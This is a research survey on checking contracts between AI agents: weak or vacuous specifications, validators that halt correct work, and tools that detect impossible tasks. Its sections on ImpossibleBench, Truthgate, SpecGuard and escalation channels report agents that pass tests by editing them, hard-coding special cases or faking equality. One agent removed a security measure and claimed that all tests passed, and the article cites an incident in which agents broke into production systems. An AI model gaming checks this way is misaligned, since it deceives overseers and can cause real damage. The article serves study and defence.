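| Valid input with a right output | The postcondition accepts it | 78 |
| Valid input with a wrong output | The postcondition rejects it | 55 |

The right outputs come mostly from the site's official tests. Most of the wrong ones come from "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break each other's programs. If a hack succeeds, the broken program's answer becomes a wrong output that the postcondition has to reject. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to turn specifications into ordinary code and run them on these cases.

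Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every case for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open models succeeded on 21.5% to 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. All of these models now have stronger successors, and each attempt had a budget of only $2.50.

The specifications often erred by accepting too much, which a developer would be likely to miss. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should on 76.6% of the problems, but this includes almost 19% of the problems where they also accepted something they shouldn't. Misunderstanding the problems doesn't fully explain the errors, because when Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which the model had written a faulty specification and asked for a Python program instead, it solved 153 of them.

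One of the faulty specifications concerns a problem that asks for all whole numbers from l to r in pairs, where the two numbers in each pair have a greatest common divisor of 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required the right number of pairs, with every number in the range and none used twice. In place of the condition on the divisor, it wrote

a % 2 != 0 || b % 2 != 0

which means that a and b are not both even. Every correct pair satisfies this, because two even numbers share the factor 2. The converse is false, since two numbers can share an odd factor. For the numbers 3 to 6, a correct answer is (3, 4) and (5, 6). A competitor's broken program had returned (4, 5) and (3, 6). Each of these pairs contains an odd number, so the specification accepts the answer, although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3. No collection of correct answers could have revealed this fault, however large.

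Another task was to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. GPT-5.3-Codex defined a function for comparing two rectangles by this value but never used it. Its specification accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle, with a value of about 17.1, although the sticks also allowed a 1 by 1 square, with a value of 16.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake on a problem about counting the points with whole-number coordinates inside a set of circles. Its postcondition recalculated the count by a long procedure that contained an error, so it rejected the correct answer of 13 for two small overlapping circles. A postcondition that repeats the whole calculation can be as wrong as the program it checks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the same problem with a simpler description.

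Asking a model to review the specification is an unreliable substitute for such tests. GPT-5.3-Codex marked 49 of its own 191 faulty specifications as correct and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test.

### Two programs, one specification

Few developers have 55 known wrong outputs for each step. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) looks for weakness in the specification alone. It calls a specification weak if two programs that satisfy it give different outputs for the same valid input, and strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input.

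Take a specification for sorting a list of whole numbers:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures |b| == |a|
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The result must be as long as the input, and its values must never decrease. An ordinary sorting program satisfies this, and so does a program that returns a list of zeros of the right length. For the input [3, 1, 2], the sorting program returns [1, 2, 3] and the other returns [0, 0, 0]. Both programs verify and their outputs differ, so the specification is weak. The pair also shows what is missing, which is a requirement that the result contain the same elements:

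```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each value occurs. Two lists in ascending order that contain the same values equally often must be identical, so the corrected specification is strong. The DafnyCert tool checks this automatically by calling the method twice on the same input and using Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. The proof can rely only on what the contract guarantees about each result, so if it succeeds, the contract allows only one result for each input.

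If the proof fails, DafnyCert searches for a second program. It makes small changes to the original, such as swapping two elements or adding 1 to a number, and keeps the versions that still verify. It then runs each version and the original on up to 200 valid inputs, stopping if their outputs differ. In a sample with 431 weak specifications, simply replacing the whole program with one that returns default values, such as 0 or an empty list, exposed 68.7% of them.

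Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks. The tool settled 91.3% of them by itself. The researchers and a Claude Sonnet 5 agent found evidence for the rest, and that evidence had to pass the same checks. Of the 3,910 specifications, 3,323 (85%) were weak, but this rate is a poor guide to specifications in general because the larger benchmark was built to include weak ones. In the smaller benchmark, 51 of 218 (23%) were weak.

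More worryingly, many of the weak specifications had been labelled "strong". In the larger benchmark's single-method files, 252 of the 359 specifications with that label (70.2%) were weak. The label there recorded how a language model had been told to write the specification. In the smaller benchmark, where people had assigned the labels, 19 specifications labelled strong were weak. One specification labelled strong was for a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its postcondition required only that the number not be negative. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original method returned 462, but a replacement that always returned 0 also passed verification.

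The definition is too strict when a task has several right answers. The Codeforces problem about pairs accepts any correct pairing. For the numbers 1 to 8, one program may return (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6), (7, 8) and another (2, 7), (4, 1), (3, 8), (6, 5). A specification that captures the task perfectly has to allow both, so it counts as weak. If a shop sorts its orders by price, two orders at the same price may come in either sequence. Most handoffs between language models also have several right answers, because there are many good ways to word a summary. The pair of outputs is still useful, but a person has to decide whether the second output is acceptable.

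A strong specification can also be wrong. The postcondition "amount == 120" allows exactly one refund, so it would count as strong even though the customer is owed 40 euros. In the smaller benchmark, Silva and colleagues found a specification that determined a unique result that didn't match the task's description. The method also covers only programs that always give the same output for the same input, which rules out a step carried out by a language model. For such a step, a developer can give the check a second output directly instead of using the second program.

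### Checks that pass on nothing

A vacuous check passes without having constrained anything. The term comes from model checking, in which software tests whether a model of a system satisfies a formula in temporal logic. Beer and colleagues developed early methods for detecting such passes, and Kupferman and Vardi extended them to more general formulas. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", a rule for the refund workflow might be

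G(refund → F confirmation)

or "whenever a refund occurs, a confirmation eventually follows". The rule is true of a system that never pays any refund. According to the definition in *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chip designs, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula is true and some part of it has no effect on the result.

A method in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) finds such parts by replacing a part with "true", then with "false", and comparing the results. It works for parts that can affect the truth of the formula in only one direction, as "confirmation" does here. Replacing "confirmation" with "true" gives a formula that always holds. Replacing it with "false" gives

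G(refund → F false), which is the same as G(¬refund)

because "false" never becomes true. If this formula also holds, the system never pays a refund, and the original rule passed without testing a single confirmation. The consensus protocol's safety property passed for the same kind of reason, since a cluster without any leader can't have two.

A formal contract can also be vacuous if its preconditions contradict each other, so that no input satisfies them. DafnyCert tests for this by having Dafny try to prove the statement "false" at the end of a proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if Dafny succeeds, the preconditions can't all be true. If it fails, the preconditions may still contain a contradiction that it didn't find.

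Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same defect in ordinary checks for agents. They call a check vacuous if it passes when the work is missing or empty, and note that an agent can pass such a check in one attempt by deleting the work. In one task, which was to repair a set of accounts, the check required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. Empty accounts satisfy both conditions, because both totals are zero and no transaction lacks a category. The prompt included an instruction not to delete rows, but no code enforced it. The refund contract avoids this problem by requiring step A to list at least one item. Without that condition, an empty list would pass the rule that every listed item must be on the order.

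Another check was supposed to catch invented court cases in legal documents. It searched the document for citations to a list of known law reports and looked up each citation it found. It passed the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100" because the search missed the citation, so nothing was looked up. An invented citation is especially likely to name a source that isn't on the list.

The fix is to check that the work exists before testing its properties. For the accounts, the check now stores the original transaction numbers and rejects the result if any are missing, which also catches an agent that deletes only some rows. When the right quantity isn't known, a minimum that is too high rejects correct work or leads a model to pad its list.

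In a catalogue of 69 agent tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defective checks that had passed review and were already in use. By their count, 20 accepted defective work, 14 still did so after a partial repair, 11 reported bad work as a fault in the checker, and 2 rejected correct work. They describe all 47 as vacuous, but this breakdown doesn't support that.

### Testing the check on an ordinary handoff

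A developer can test a check before any agent uses it, by giving it outputs for which the right verdict is already known. Here are four for step B of the refund workflow, with the verdicts of two possible postconditions:

| Output of step B | Right verdict | "Above 0, at most the order total" | "Equals the prices of the listed items" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 euros for one item | Accept | Accept | Accept |
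| 120 euros for one item | Reject | **Accept** | Reject |
| 35 euros for one item, after an agreed deduction | Accept | Accept | **Reject** |
| 0 euros for an empty list | Reject | Reject | **Accept** |

The verdicts in bold are wrong. None of these mistakes appear when the output is ordinary and correct, so a faulty check can look fine in a demonstration.

The easiest way to produce wrong outputs is to take a correct one and damage it. For a handoff, one can change an amount, swap two customers' order numbers, list an item twice, delete a constraint, or keep every field but empty its contents. The developer should decide whether each damaged output is wrong before running the check, because it is tempting to excuse an output that the check has accepted. The damage must also break the requirement being tested. When Bhardwaj and colleagues emptied the functions in a set of software tests,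 the result satisfied one task's rule that the tests must not contain a fixed waiting time.

When a contract is tested on damaged results, the variety of the damage matters more than the number of cases. After repairing their checks, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran them on 171 results that they had emptied or overwritten with filler, the same kinds of damage that had guided the repairs. The checks rejected every one. The researchers then froze the checks and tried results that kept their structure but had lost their content. The checks accepted 14 of 60, or 23.3%. One was a data-processing agreement with all the required headings and no text beneath them. The researchers had already fixed this fault in a similar check for another kind of document, but not in this one.

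Some of the wrong outputs used to test a contract should come from someone who hasn't seen the check. Bhardwaj and colleagues showed five coding agents only a task description and a correct result, and asked for versions that met the literal requirement but defeated its purpose. The 38 versions exposed 16 defects. One version was a confidentiality agreement that kept a required heading above a clause that cancelled the obligation. In others, the agents deleted the faulty item instead of repairing it. One of the 38 was not wrong, because it only changed a quantity from 50 to 50.0. A check that rejects all 38 could still accept up to about 9% of such outputs, at the 95% confidence level.

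When an output is empty, the check should report that the work is wrong, not that the check couldn't run. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, 84 of 233 altered results at one stage led to a report that the check couldn't run. The count of wrongly accepted results left these cases out, so it looked perfect. A harness that fails open would pass an empty output of this kind to the next step.

If a test replaces an outside system with a fake one, the fake must be as strict as the real system. A software installer in the same project passed its test because the fake system reported success for every installation, while many real systems refuse that kind of installation. A test of the refund workflow would have the same flaw if its fake payment service confirmed every transfer.

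Unusual correct outputs are the hardest test cases to invent. Before their larger tests, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six defects by reading the checks and trying them by hand. The documentation mentioned three of the four defects that let bad work through, but neither of the two that rejected good work. Six cases are very few, but a plausible explanation is that the author of a check thinks about the errors it will miss, whereas a correct output that it rejects is usually one the author never thought of. Past cases are therefore a better source of test cases than imagination. A shop could run a new refund check on last year's refunds, including those that an employee had to settle by hand.

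## What happens when the contract is wrong or impossible to satisfy?

A contract that rejects correct outputs can make a workflow perform worse than it would with no contract. The clearest evidence comes from *Maat* (Elina, 2026), which describes a program that checks handoffs between agents. The first version claimed that the program improved results in all six workflows tested. Elina withdrew that claim in a second version, dated September 2026, after finding that more than a third of the program's interventions had stopped correct work.

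### A validator that stopped correct work

Maat checks each handoff with fixed rules rather than a language model. It compares the data with an "anchor", a record of what the workflow may do, such as the largest permitted discount or the expected insurance payout. Elina tested it on six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and planted errors in the agents' data. In each of the 522 trials, Maat was off, only logging its findings, or able to halt the work. In one insurance case, Maat halted a payout of 1,310 euros where the correct amount was 810.

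A halted run delivers no result, so the automatic scorers needed a rule for it. Elina's rule was to give full marks only if the halt had stopped a planted error. But the scorers for three workflows gave full marks for any early halt, so a validator that halted every run at the first handoff would have received full marks on all three. Two other scorers accepted any blocking finding as proof that the validator had caught the planted error.

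Elina then read all 94 halts. In 45 cases the validator had stopped a planted error, and in 13 it had stopped an error that nobody had planted. One halt was a justified request for help, and the other 35 were false alarms.

| Workflow | Halts | False alarms | Change in score, confirmed halts only | Change in score, unconfirmed halts count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and invoicing | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
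| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| E-commerce | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

The fourth column compares runs with and without the validator, leaving out runs that the validator halted without a confirmed error. It therefore shows how much the validator helps when it is right. With the validator, scores rose in five workflows and hardly changed in software development. In hospital triage, only 9 of 25 pairs of runs remain in the comparison.

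The last column counts every unconfirmed halt as failed work, and by that measure the checked runs did worse than the unchecked ones in four workflows. The measure is somewhat too harsh, because it counts 39 halts as failures and the hand review found only 35 false alarms. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the halt. It is much smaller if a nurse can release a wrongly blocked record in a minute than if the patient's case stops.

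All 35 false alarms came from faults in the validator:

- In 22 cases, the validator had carried over its record of failures from earlier trials and switched to its strictest level, which required a source for every value. The agents had supplied sources for individual fields, but the validator looked for them only at the top level of the data.
- In 8 cases, it treated a correct empty answer, such as no declared allergies, as missing work.
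- In 4 cases, an agent had correctly denied an insurance claim, and the validator compared the payout of 0 euros with the amount due on a valid claim.
- In one case, it read the number of transactions per country as a tax rate.

Rejecting empty outputs helps prevent checks from passing only because there was nothing to check. But a patient may have no allergies, so the contract also needs a value such as "none_declared".

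The anchor can also be right for some cases and wrong for others. In the sales workflow, the anchor contained one customer's contract, and the validator applied those terms to all five simulated customers.

Elina works for SynWe, which owns Maat, and does not publish the validator's internal rules, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the results. The false alarms are the more credible part of the paper because reporting them goes against the company's interest. SynWe has since fixed the faults and replayed the saved outputs, but Elina reports no new live runs. Elina recommends running a new contract in log-only mode first to see what the validator would have blocked. A shop could do this with its refund check while employees still approve the payments.

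### Contracts that no honest work can satisfy

A contract can be wrong enough to reject every correct output, so that an agent can pass only by doing something the contract's author didn't intend. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created such contracts in *ImpossibleBench* to measure how agents react. They took programming tasks from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the task descriptions.

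For the refund calculation, where one item costs 40 euros, the two alterations would look like this:

```
one-off        refund(1 item) must equal 50

conflicting    refund(1 item) must equal 40
               refund(1 item) must equal 50
```

Code can pass the one-off version by returning 50 for this input and the right amount for every other input. No ordinary function can pass the conflicting version, because it would have to return two different results for the same input. An agent can still pass by editing the tests, by making the function count its calls and change its result on the second one, or by returning an object that compares as equal to whatever the test checks it against. Zhong and colleagues observed all of these methods.

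The instructions told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests unmodified, and stop and explain if they found a faulty one, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are small and self-contained. On some tasks, the prompt's wording made a large difference. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under a loose prompt and on 1% under the strictest.

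Newer models vary just as widely. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible ones, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. They cheated only on one-off tasks, by writing special cases into their code. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of SWE-bench tasks with similar alterations.

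Such an agent can do more damage than it would by leaving the task unfinished. In one of Biyani and Dvijotham's examples, the task asked for a security measure that resets a user's session identifier. An altered test failed when the measure was present, so the agent removed the measure and reported that all tests passed.

### Proving a conflict before the agent starts

SpecGuard looks for such contradictions before any agent works on the task. It uses three agents and Lean, the proof language that Vero also uses:

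1. The first agent reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests. It writes a small program in Lean that models the intended behaviour.
2. The second agent translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right.
3. The third agent connects the two by working out which input to the model corresponds to each test.
4. Lean runs the model on those inputs and checks a proof that at least one test demands a different result.

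In one task, the web framework Django had to print years with four digits, so that the year 1 would appear as 0001, but an altered test required 001. The first agent's model added zeros until the year had four digits, and Lean confirmed that this rule could never produce 001.

If the first agent could see the tests, it might copy the faulty requirement into its model, and the model and the tests would then agree despite the fault.

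Biyani and Dvijotham ran SpecGuard on 349 altered SWE-bench tasks with four models. Claude Fable 5 detected the most conflicts, 72.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol certified the most with a Lean proof, 51.1%. They also compared SpecGuard using GPT-5.6 Sol with a simpler method, in which the same model inspected the code and tests and gave its opinion five times, with the majority deciding:

| | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
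|---|---|---|
| Conflict detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Cost per task | $0.26 | $0.84 |

SpecGuard missed far fewer conflicts than the judge because it returned "inconclusive" for a third of the tasks, not because it detected more conflicts. The judge always reached a verdict. SpecGuard's value therefore depends on what the harness does with inconclusive tasks. If the harness lets them through, 43% of the broken tasks reach the agent, slightly more than with the judge. If it blocks them, it stops about 92% of the broken tasks but also holds back about 24% of the sound ones.

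Some of the inconclusive results are correct. One task description concerned the size of stacked matrices, while the altered test required a wrong value from a matrix multiplication. The description didn't mention multiplication, so SpecGuard had no basis for a verdict. Of the 349 altered tests, 51 concerned behaviour that the task description did not cover.

The researchers also collected 22 real conflicts from GitHub. SpecGuard, again with GPT-5.6 Sol, identified nine of them and produced a certificate for eight of those nine. It wrongly found no conflict in one case and was inconclusive in the other twelve.

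### What a certificate does not prove

The certificate establishes the statement

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

which means that no implementation f can satisfy both the formal specification and the formal tests. Language models wrote both of these, and Lean can't check whether they match the English description and the original tests. If the first agent misunderstood the task, Lean may certify a conflict that doesn't exist.

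An expert in Lean examined 60 certificates for altered tasks and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 15 from Claude Fable 5 and all 15 from Claude Opus 5 were faithful, compared with 12 of 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 15 from Kimi K3. Every task contained a conflict, so even the spurious certificates came with the right verdict. The audit therefore doesn't measure how often models produce a certificate for a task that has no conflict.

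One certificate was vacuous because the connecting code would have reported a failed test even if the test had been correct. The altered test required an error when a program saved a figure, although saving should have succeeded. The formal model could not represent errors, so the connecting code reported a failure without checking what the test required.

The model of the task also returns exactly one output for each input, so if a task has several right answers, a test that requires a different one could look like a conflict. Even a faithful certificate doesn't show whether the description or the test is wrong. Biyani and Dvijotham assume the description is right, but in a real project the test may be correct and the description out of date.

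A verdict of "no conflict" has no proof behind it. It doesn't guarantee that any program can satisfy both the description and the tests.

Translation is also the main source of SpecGuard's errors. Among 99 wrong verdicts the researchers examined, 69% came from the step that connects tests to the model, and none came from Lean's proof checking. Certification with GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 51.1% to 67.0% when the second agent received the original test alongside the altered one, which shows it what is in dispute. Outside an experiment, an older version of a contract could serve the same purpose if somebody kept it.

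### Letting the agent prove that a specification is broken

If the contract is already formal, an agent can prove that it is broken without first translating it. Ye and colleagues built this option into Vero, their benchmark of verified software. Each specification S there is a statement about an implementation, so an agent may prove either that its code satisfies S or that no code can:

¬∃ impl. S(impl)

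It may also prove that several specifications contradict each other, although each could be satisfied alone:

¬∃ impl. S₁(impl) ∧ S₂(impl)

When the benchmark supplies the code and asks only for proofs, the agent may prove that this code violates a specification.

One contradiction concerned Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. One specification required the decoder to recognize "=" as padding. Another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character order, which includes "=". Human reviewers had missed the conflict, but GPT-5.5 proved it with essentially a one-line argument. Ye and colleagues then excluded "=" from the rejected range.

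While the benchmark was being built, comparing each finding with the original software confirmed 38 defects in 9 of the 43 repositories. Eighteen were mistranslated definitions and 17 were missing conditions. For instance, under several specifications, combining two lists of bits preserves the length of the first, which is false if the second is shorter. One auditing agent found 33 of the defects and another found 30, including only five that the first had missed.

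Proving that a contract is wrong doesn't show how to fix it. When Ye and colleagues repaired four specifications that fail for very long lists, their first draft still failed for even longer ones, and the second auditor rejected it. They eventually proved that the reference code satisfies each of the repaired specifications in that repository. A similar check is useful for any contract, because a single correct output that passes shows that the contract can be satisfied.

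The audit route can't find a specification that is too weak. For example, the postcondition that let a program always return 0 is easy to satisfy, so no proof of impossibility exists. Ye and colleagues therefore still rely on people to review what each specification means.

### Giving agents a way to report the problem

Few handoffs have a contract in a proof language, so an agent usually needs a simpler way to report that something is wrong. Zhong and colleagues tested one on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Their prompt already told agents to stop if a test was faulty, but after each failed submission the harness returned the errors and let the agent try again. They added a phrase the agent could submit to end the run and flag the task for a person. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option had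 much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) separated the effect of a reporting tool from that of a rule against cheating. Eight models worked on nine programming problems whose tests had real defects, such as rejecting valid solutions. Some runs included a tool for reporting a problem, some included a written policy against editing tests or hard-coding answers, and some included both. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

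| Provided to the agent | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and policy | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and the two that still cheated were Gemini models. The share of problems solved rose only slightly, from 50.6% to 52.5%. An agent could report a defect and still submit a solution.

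Of the 154 reports, 153 also named the real defect. But every problem on which agents had the tool was defective, so the experiment can't show how often they would wrongly report a sound contract. The agents were also told that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so it's hard to separate the tool's effect from that of the advice. And nine problems from a single benchmark are a narrow basis for conclusions about other work.

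Agents often notice a defect without mentioning it in their answer. In Gomez's runs, agents raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of cases, but in only 11.8% of final answers. Ghosh found that the Claude models, when asked for a final report, disclosed the special case in all 55 runs in which they had cheated. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 such runs, mostly because they wrote no message at all. A harness can therefore obtain some of this information by requiring a report at the end of each step.

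The lack of a legitimate exit may also have contributed to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in an internal security test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gomez, some of the test's tasks were impossible as configured, and the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting them. OpenAI's review lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among four contributing patterns.

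### What a useful report contains

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied coding agents whose environment blocked a solvable task, for example by making the source files read-only. In nearly all runs that needed outside help, the agent had gathered enough evidence to recognize this, but 34.0% of these runs continued until their budget of 80 steps ran out. Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person reduced that share to 6.7%, though it also led to a few premature handoffs, where another attempt would have solved the problem. When an agent does hand off a problem, its report must give the next person enough information to continue.

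The reports almost always named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had already done and whether it had tested its changes. Without that information, a person may have to repeat the work or rely on an untested change.

In the refund workflow, a report might concern the item returned without its charger, for which the correct refund is 35 euros but the contract requires 40. Without a way to report this, the agent can only pay 40 euros, which is wrong but passes, or keep failing. A report could look like this:

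```
status        contract_problem
condition     amount = summed prices of the returned items
conflict      item 2 costs 40 euros, agreed deduction 5 euros
              (source: customer's message and shop's reply)
proposal      refund 35 euros
work so far   order and messages read, no payment made
not checked   whether the charger is really missing
needed        decision by the refunds team
```

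The harness can verify parts of this report automatically. It can run the check on 35 euros to confirm that the contract rejects it, look up the messages, and confirm that no payment has gone out. The refunds team decides whether the shop should honour the deduction.

Filing the report must not give the agent any new power. If it also relaxed the contract or released the payment, an agent could easily get around the contract by filing a false report. The harness should therefore keep the payment blocked and record the step as "reported", not "done". It should also count unfounded reports, as Song counts avoidable abstentions.

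Training needs a similar option. The Dafny training environment described earlier gave no credit for proving that a contract was impossible, so a model given such a contract could not earn a high score honestly. A better scheme would reward such a proof if it passed an independent check, but still penalize false claims that a contract is broken.

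## How well do agent programs in use check their model's outputs?

Most of the checks described so far come from experiments, but Weng and colleagues studied programs that people already use. They examined 40 popular open-source agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Gemini CLI and the personal assistant OpenClaw, and found 496 places where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. In 82% of these calls, code checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every condition the researchers considered necessary.

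### Reconstructing the contract a call needs

Reading a program shows which checks it has, but not which ones it lacks. Weng and colleagues therefore needed a description of each call that didn't depend on its existing checks. Four language-model agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, did the analysis:

1. The first agent read the program and described what the call has to achieve. The description had to remain true even if the developers replaced the prompt, the schema and all the checks.
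2. The second agent saw only this description, never the code, and derived the conditions that the call needs. It could include a condition only if it could name a concrete failure that would otherwise be possible, and only if the condition rejected no legitimate reply.
3. The third agent read only the code and listed the conditions that the program already imposes.
4. The fourth agent compared the two lists and decided whether the program met each needed condition.

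The description of step B in the refund workflow might be "Calculate the refund for the returned items, which the next step will pay." An agent can infer from this that the refund must not exceed what the customer paid, even if the shop's code has no such limit.

Three of the paper's authors reviewed the agents' work and made 17,428 judgments. Two worked independently, and the third resolved their 604 disagreements. They checked a random sample in the two largest stages and every item in the others. When they reviewed the needed conditions, they couldn't see the code either. The final data contain 2,699 needed conditions and 5,017 existing ones.

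### Replies that decide what happens next

One reply can contain several outputs with different uses, such as a tool call and a message to the user. Weng and colleagues split the replies into 917 outputs and traced where each one goes. They found that 437 of them (48%) can determine which operation runs next or can themselves run as code. Of these, 175 were free text, which is harder to check than a choice from a fixed list.

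Of the 437 outputs, 73% went only to the program or another model, so no user saw them before they took effect. These figures show where an output can go but don't measure how often it changes what the program does.

Calls whose outputs can steer the program lacked 61% of the conditions they needed, only slightly less than the 66% for other calls.

### How 82% and 5.3% can both be true

The 82% counts every call that has at least one code check before it and one after it. The 5.3%, or 26 of the 492 calls with needed conditions to compare, counts only calls that meet all of those conditions. The refund harness could belong to the first group and not the second:

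| Condition that step B needs | Check in the code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one returned item, none listed twice, all on the order | The list is not empty | Partly met |
| An amount above 0 and at most what the customer paid | The amount is a number | Partly met |

This call has a check on each side, but it would still accept an item from another order or a refund of 4,000 euros.

The all-or-nothing scoring also makes 5.3% look worse than it is. A typical task in the study needs four conditions, and the programs met 37% of all needed conditions. If each condition independently had a 37% chance of being met, only 0.37⁴, or about 2%, of calls with four conditions would meet them all. Even at 80% per condition, only 41% would. The 63% share of unmet conditions and the finding that the median call met a third of its contract are therefore more informative.

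For most of the gaps, a check existed but covered too little. Programs partly met 39% of the needed conditions and had no check for another 15%. For 5%, the code allowed exactly what the condition forbids, and for 4%, the check came too late or was too weak.

Postconditions had the most gaps, with 72% unmet, although code enforced 97% of those that existed. The existing checks mostly served to keep the program running. Weng and colleagues counted 557 checks that extract or tidy the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors or retry, but only 114 that compare a value with a permitted list or range.

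Developers also left some easy checks to the model. In prompts, 67% of the conditions were only requests, and code could have tested the 268 of these that concerned form. TradingAgents, for instance, prompts a model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. Withholding a capability altogether is the strongest protection, but developers did this for only 25% of the conditions that called for it.

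### How reliable is the reconstructed contract?

These shares depend on whether the conditions listed as needed are in fact necessary, and other analysts might have drawn up a different list. A stricter list would produce more gaps. All four agents also use the same model, so they could share a misunderstanding that human review might not catch.

The reviewers' agreement on the needed conditions was 0.95 on AC1, a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, but 0.60 on the more common Cohen's kappa. Weng and colleagues explain that kappa can be low when reviewers approve nearly everything, even if they rarely disagree. The high agreement therefore comes mostly from items that both reviewers approved, and they agreed less about which items were faulty.

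The first agent had read the code, so its descriptions could have repeated the developers' own choices. That would probably make the programs look better, because the needed conditions would resemble the existing ones. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this reason, and excluding them changed the share of unmet conditions by less than one percentage point.

The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the main finding doesn't depend on them. Many of the individual gaps are obvious in the code.

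### The recurring gaps

Ten patterns account for 1,685 of the 1,697 gaps:

| Pattern | Gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs not checked | 330 | Continue calls a model without checking the prompt |
| Content not checked | 253 | AgenticSeek keeps a summary even if it is empty |
| Format only partly checked | 249 | STORM writes an empty section into an article |
| Task not fully stated | 242 | CodeWhale doesn't tell its routing model that the user's request is data |
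| Failure treated as a normal result | 146 | Gemini CLI allows an action when its policy check fails |
| Action not compared with the permitted ones | 138 | Goose accepts the names of tools it didn't offer |
| Check missing on some paths | 101 | SWE-agent limits a reply to one action only if the model uses function calls |
| Request put together badly | 93 | PentAGI inserts raw tool output into a prompt |
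| Too much authority | 90 | OpenManus lets its planner delete plans |
| Condition only requested | 43 | Gemini CLI trusts a model's "no change" flag |

STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, looks for the wrong thing when it checks a model's verdict on a topic. It asks the model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests either "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No" and approves it after any other reply, including a lower-case "no" or a refusal to answer. If the code accepted only the exact reply "Yes.", an unexpected reply would block the topic.

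Gemini CLI has an optional policy check that fails open. Before a tool runs, a model judges the proposed call against a set of security rules and can approve it, refuse it or leave the decision to the user. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails, the code returns "allow". The function can end in six ways, five of which allow the call. Two later safeguards would block the call if the policy check reported an error, but the function returns an ordinary approval instead.

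JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, gives a model a list of candidate tools and asks it to choose one. When Weng and colleagues tested it with an empty list and no attacker involved, the model still named a tool in all five runs. JARVIS accepted the names because they existed in its full catalogue. Comparing the choice with the list would have caught the error, though the model would also need a valid way to choose no tool, such as answering "none".

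A correct check helps only if the program acts on the result. Skyvern, which operates web browsers, has a policy engine that denied a forbidden click in every test run, but the code that performs the click never read the decision.

### From a gap to a failure

A gap can cause harm only if a bad reply gets through it and something then acts on that reply. Weng and colleagues examined all 1,697 gaps by hand and judged 290 of them (17%) technically exploitable. They excluded 716 because they arose before there was a reply, and 303 because another check made the bad value harmless.

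They also excluded 132 gaps that could only make a run fail or lower the quality of its result. The 17% therefore measures security problems, such as unauthorized actions, and not ordinary errors.

For 114 of the 290 exploitable gaps, adding the missing check would have blocked the path to harm or at least narrowed it. In the other 176, the missing check was unrelated to the harm, such as a rule against empty replies. The 114 gaps came from 60 faults, which Weng and colleagues call mechanisms. They rated 9 of the faults as critical and 21 as high on a standard severity scale. Only an attacker could trigger 38 of the 60, a model's own mistake could trigger 5, and either could trigger the remaining 17.

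The researchers then tried to trigger each fault and succeeded with 38 of the 60. Two of the 38 needed no model reply. For the others, they used one model, deepseek-v4-flash, and tried up to ten versions of the input until one worked. The tests show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often they would happen with the models the programs normally use.

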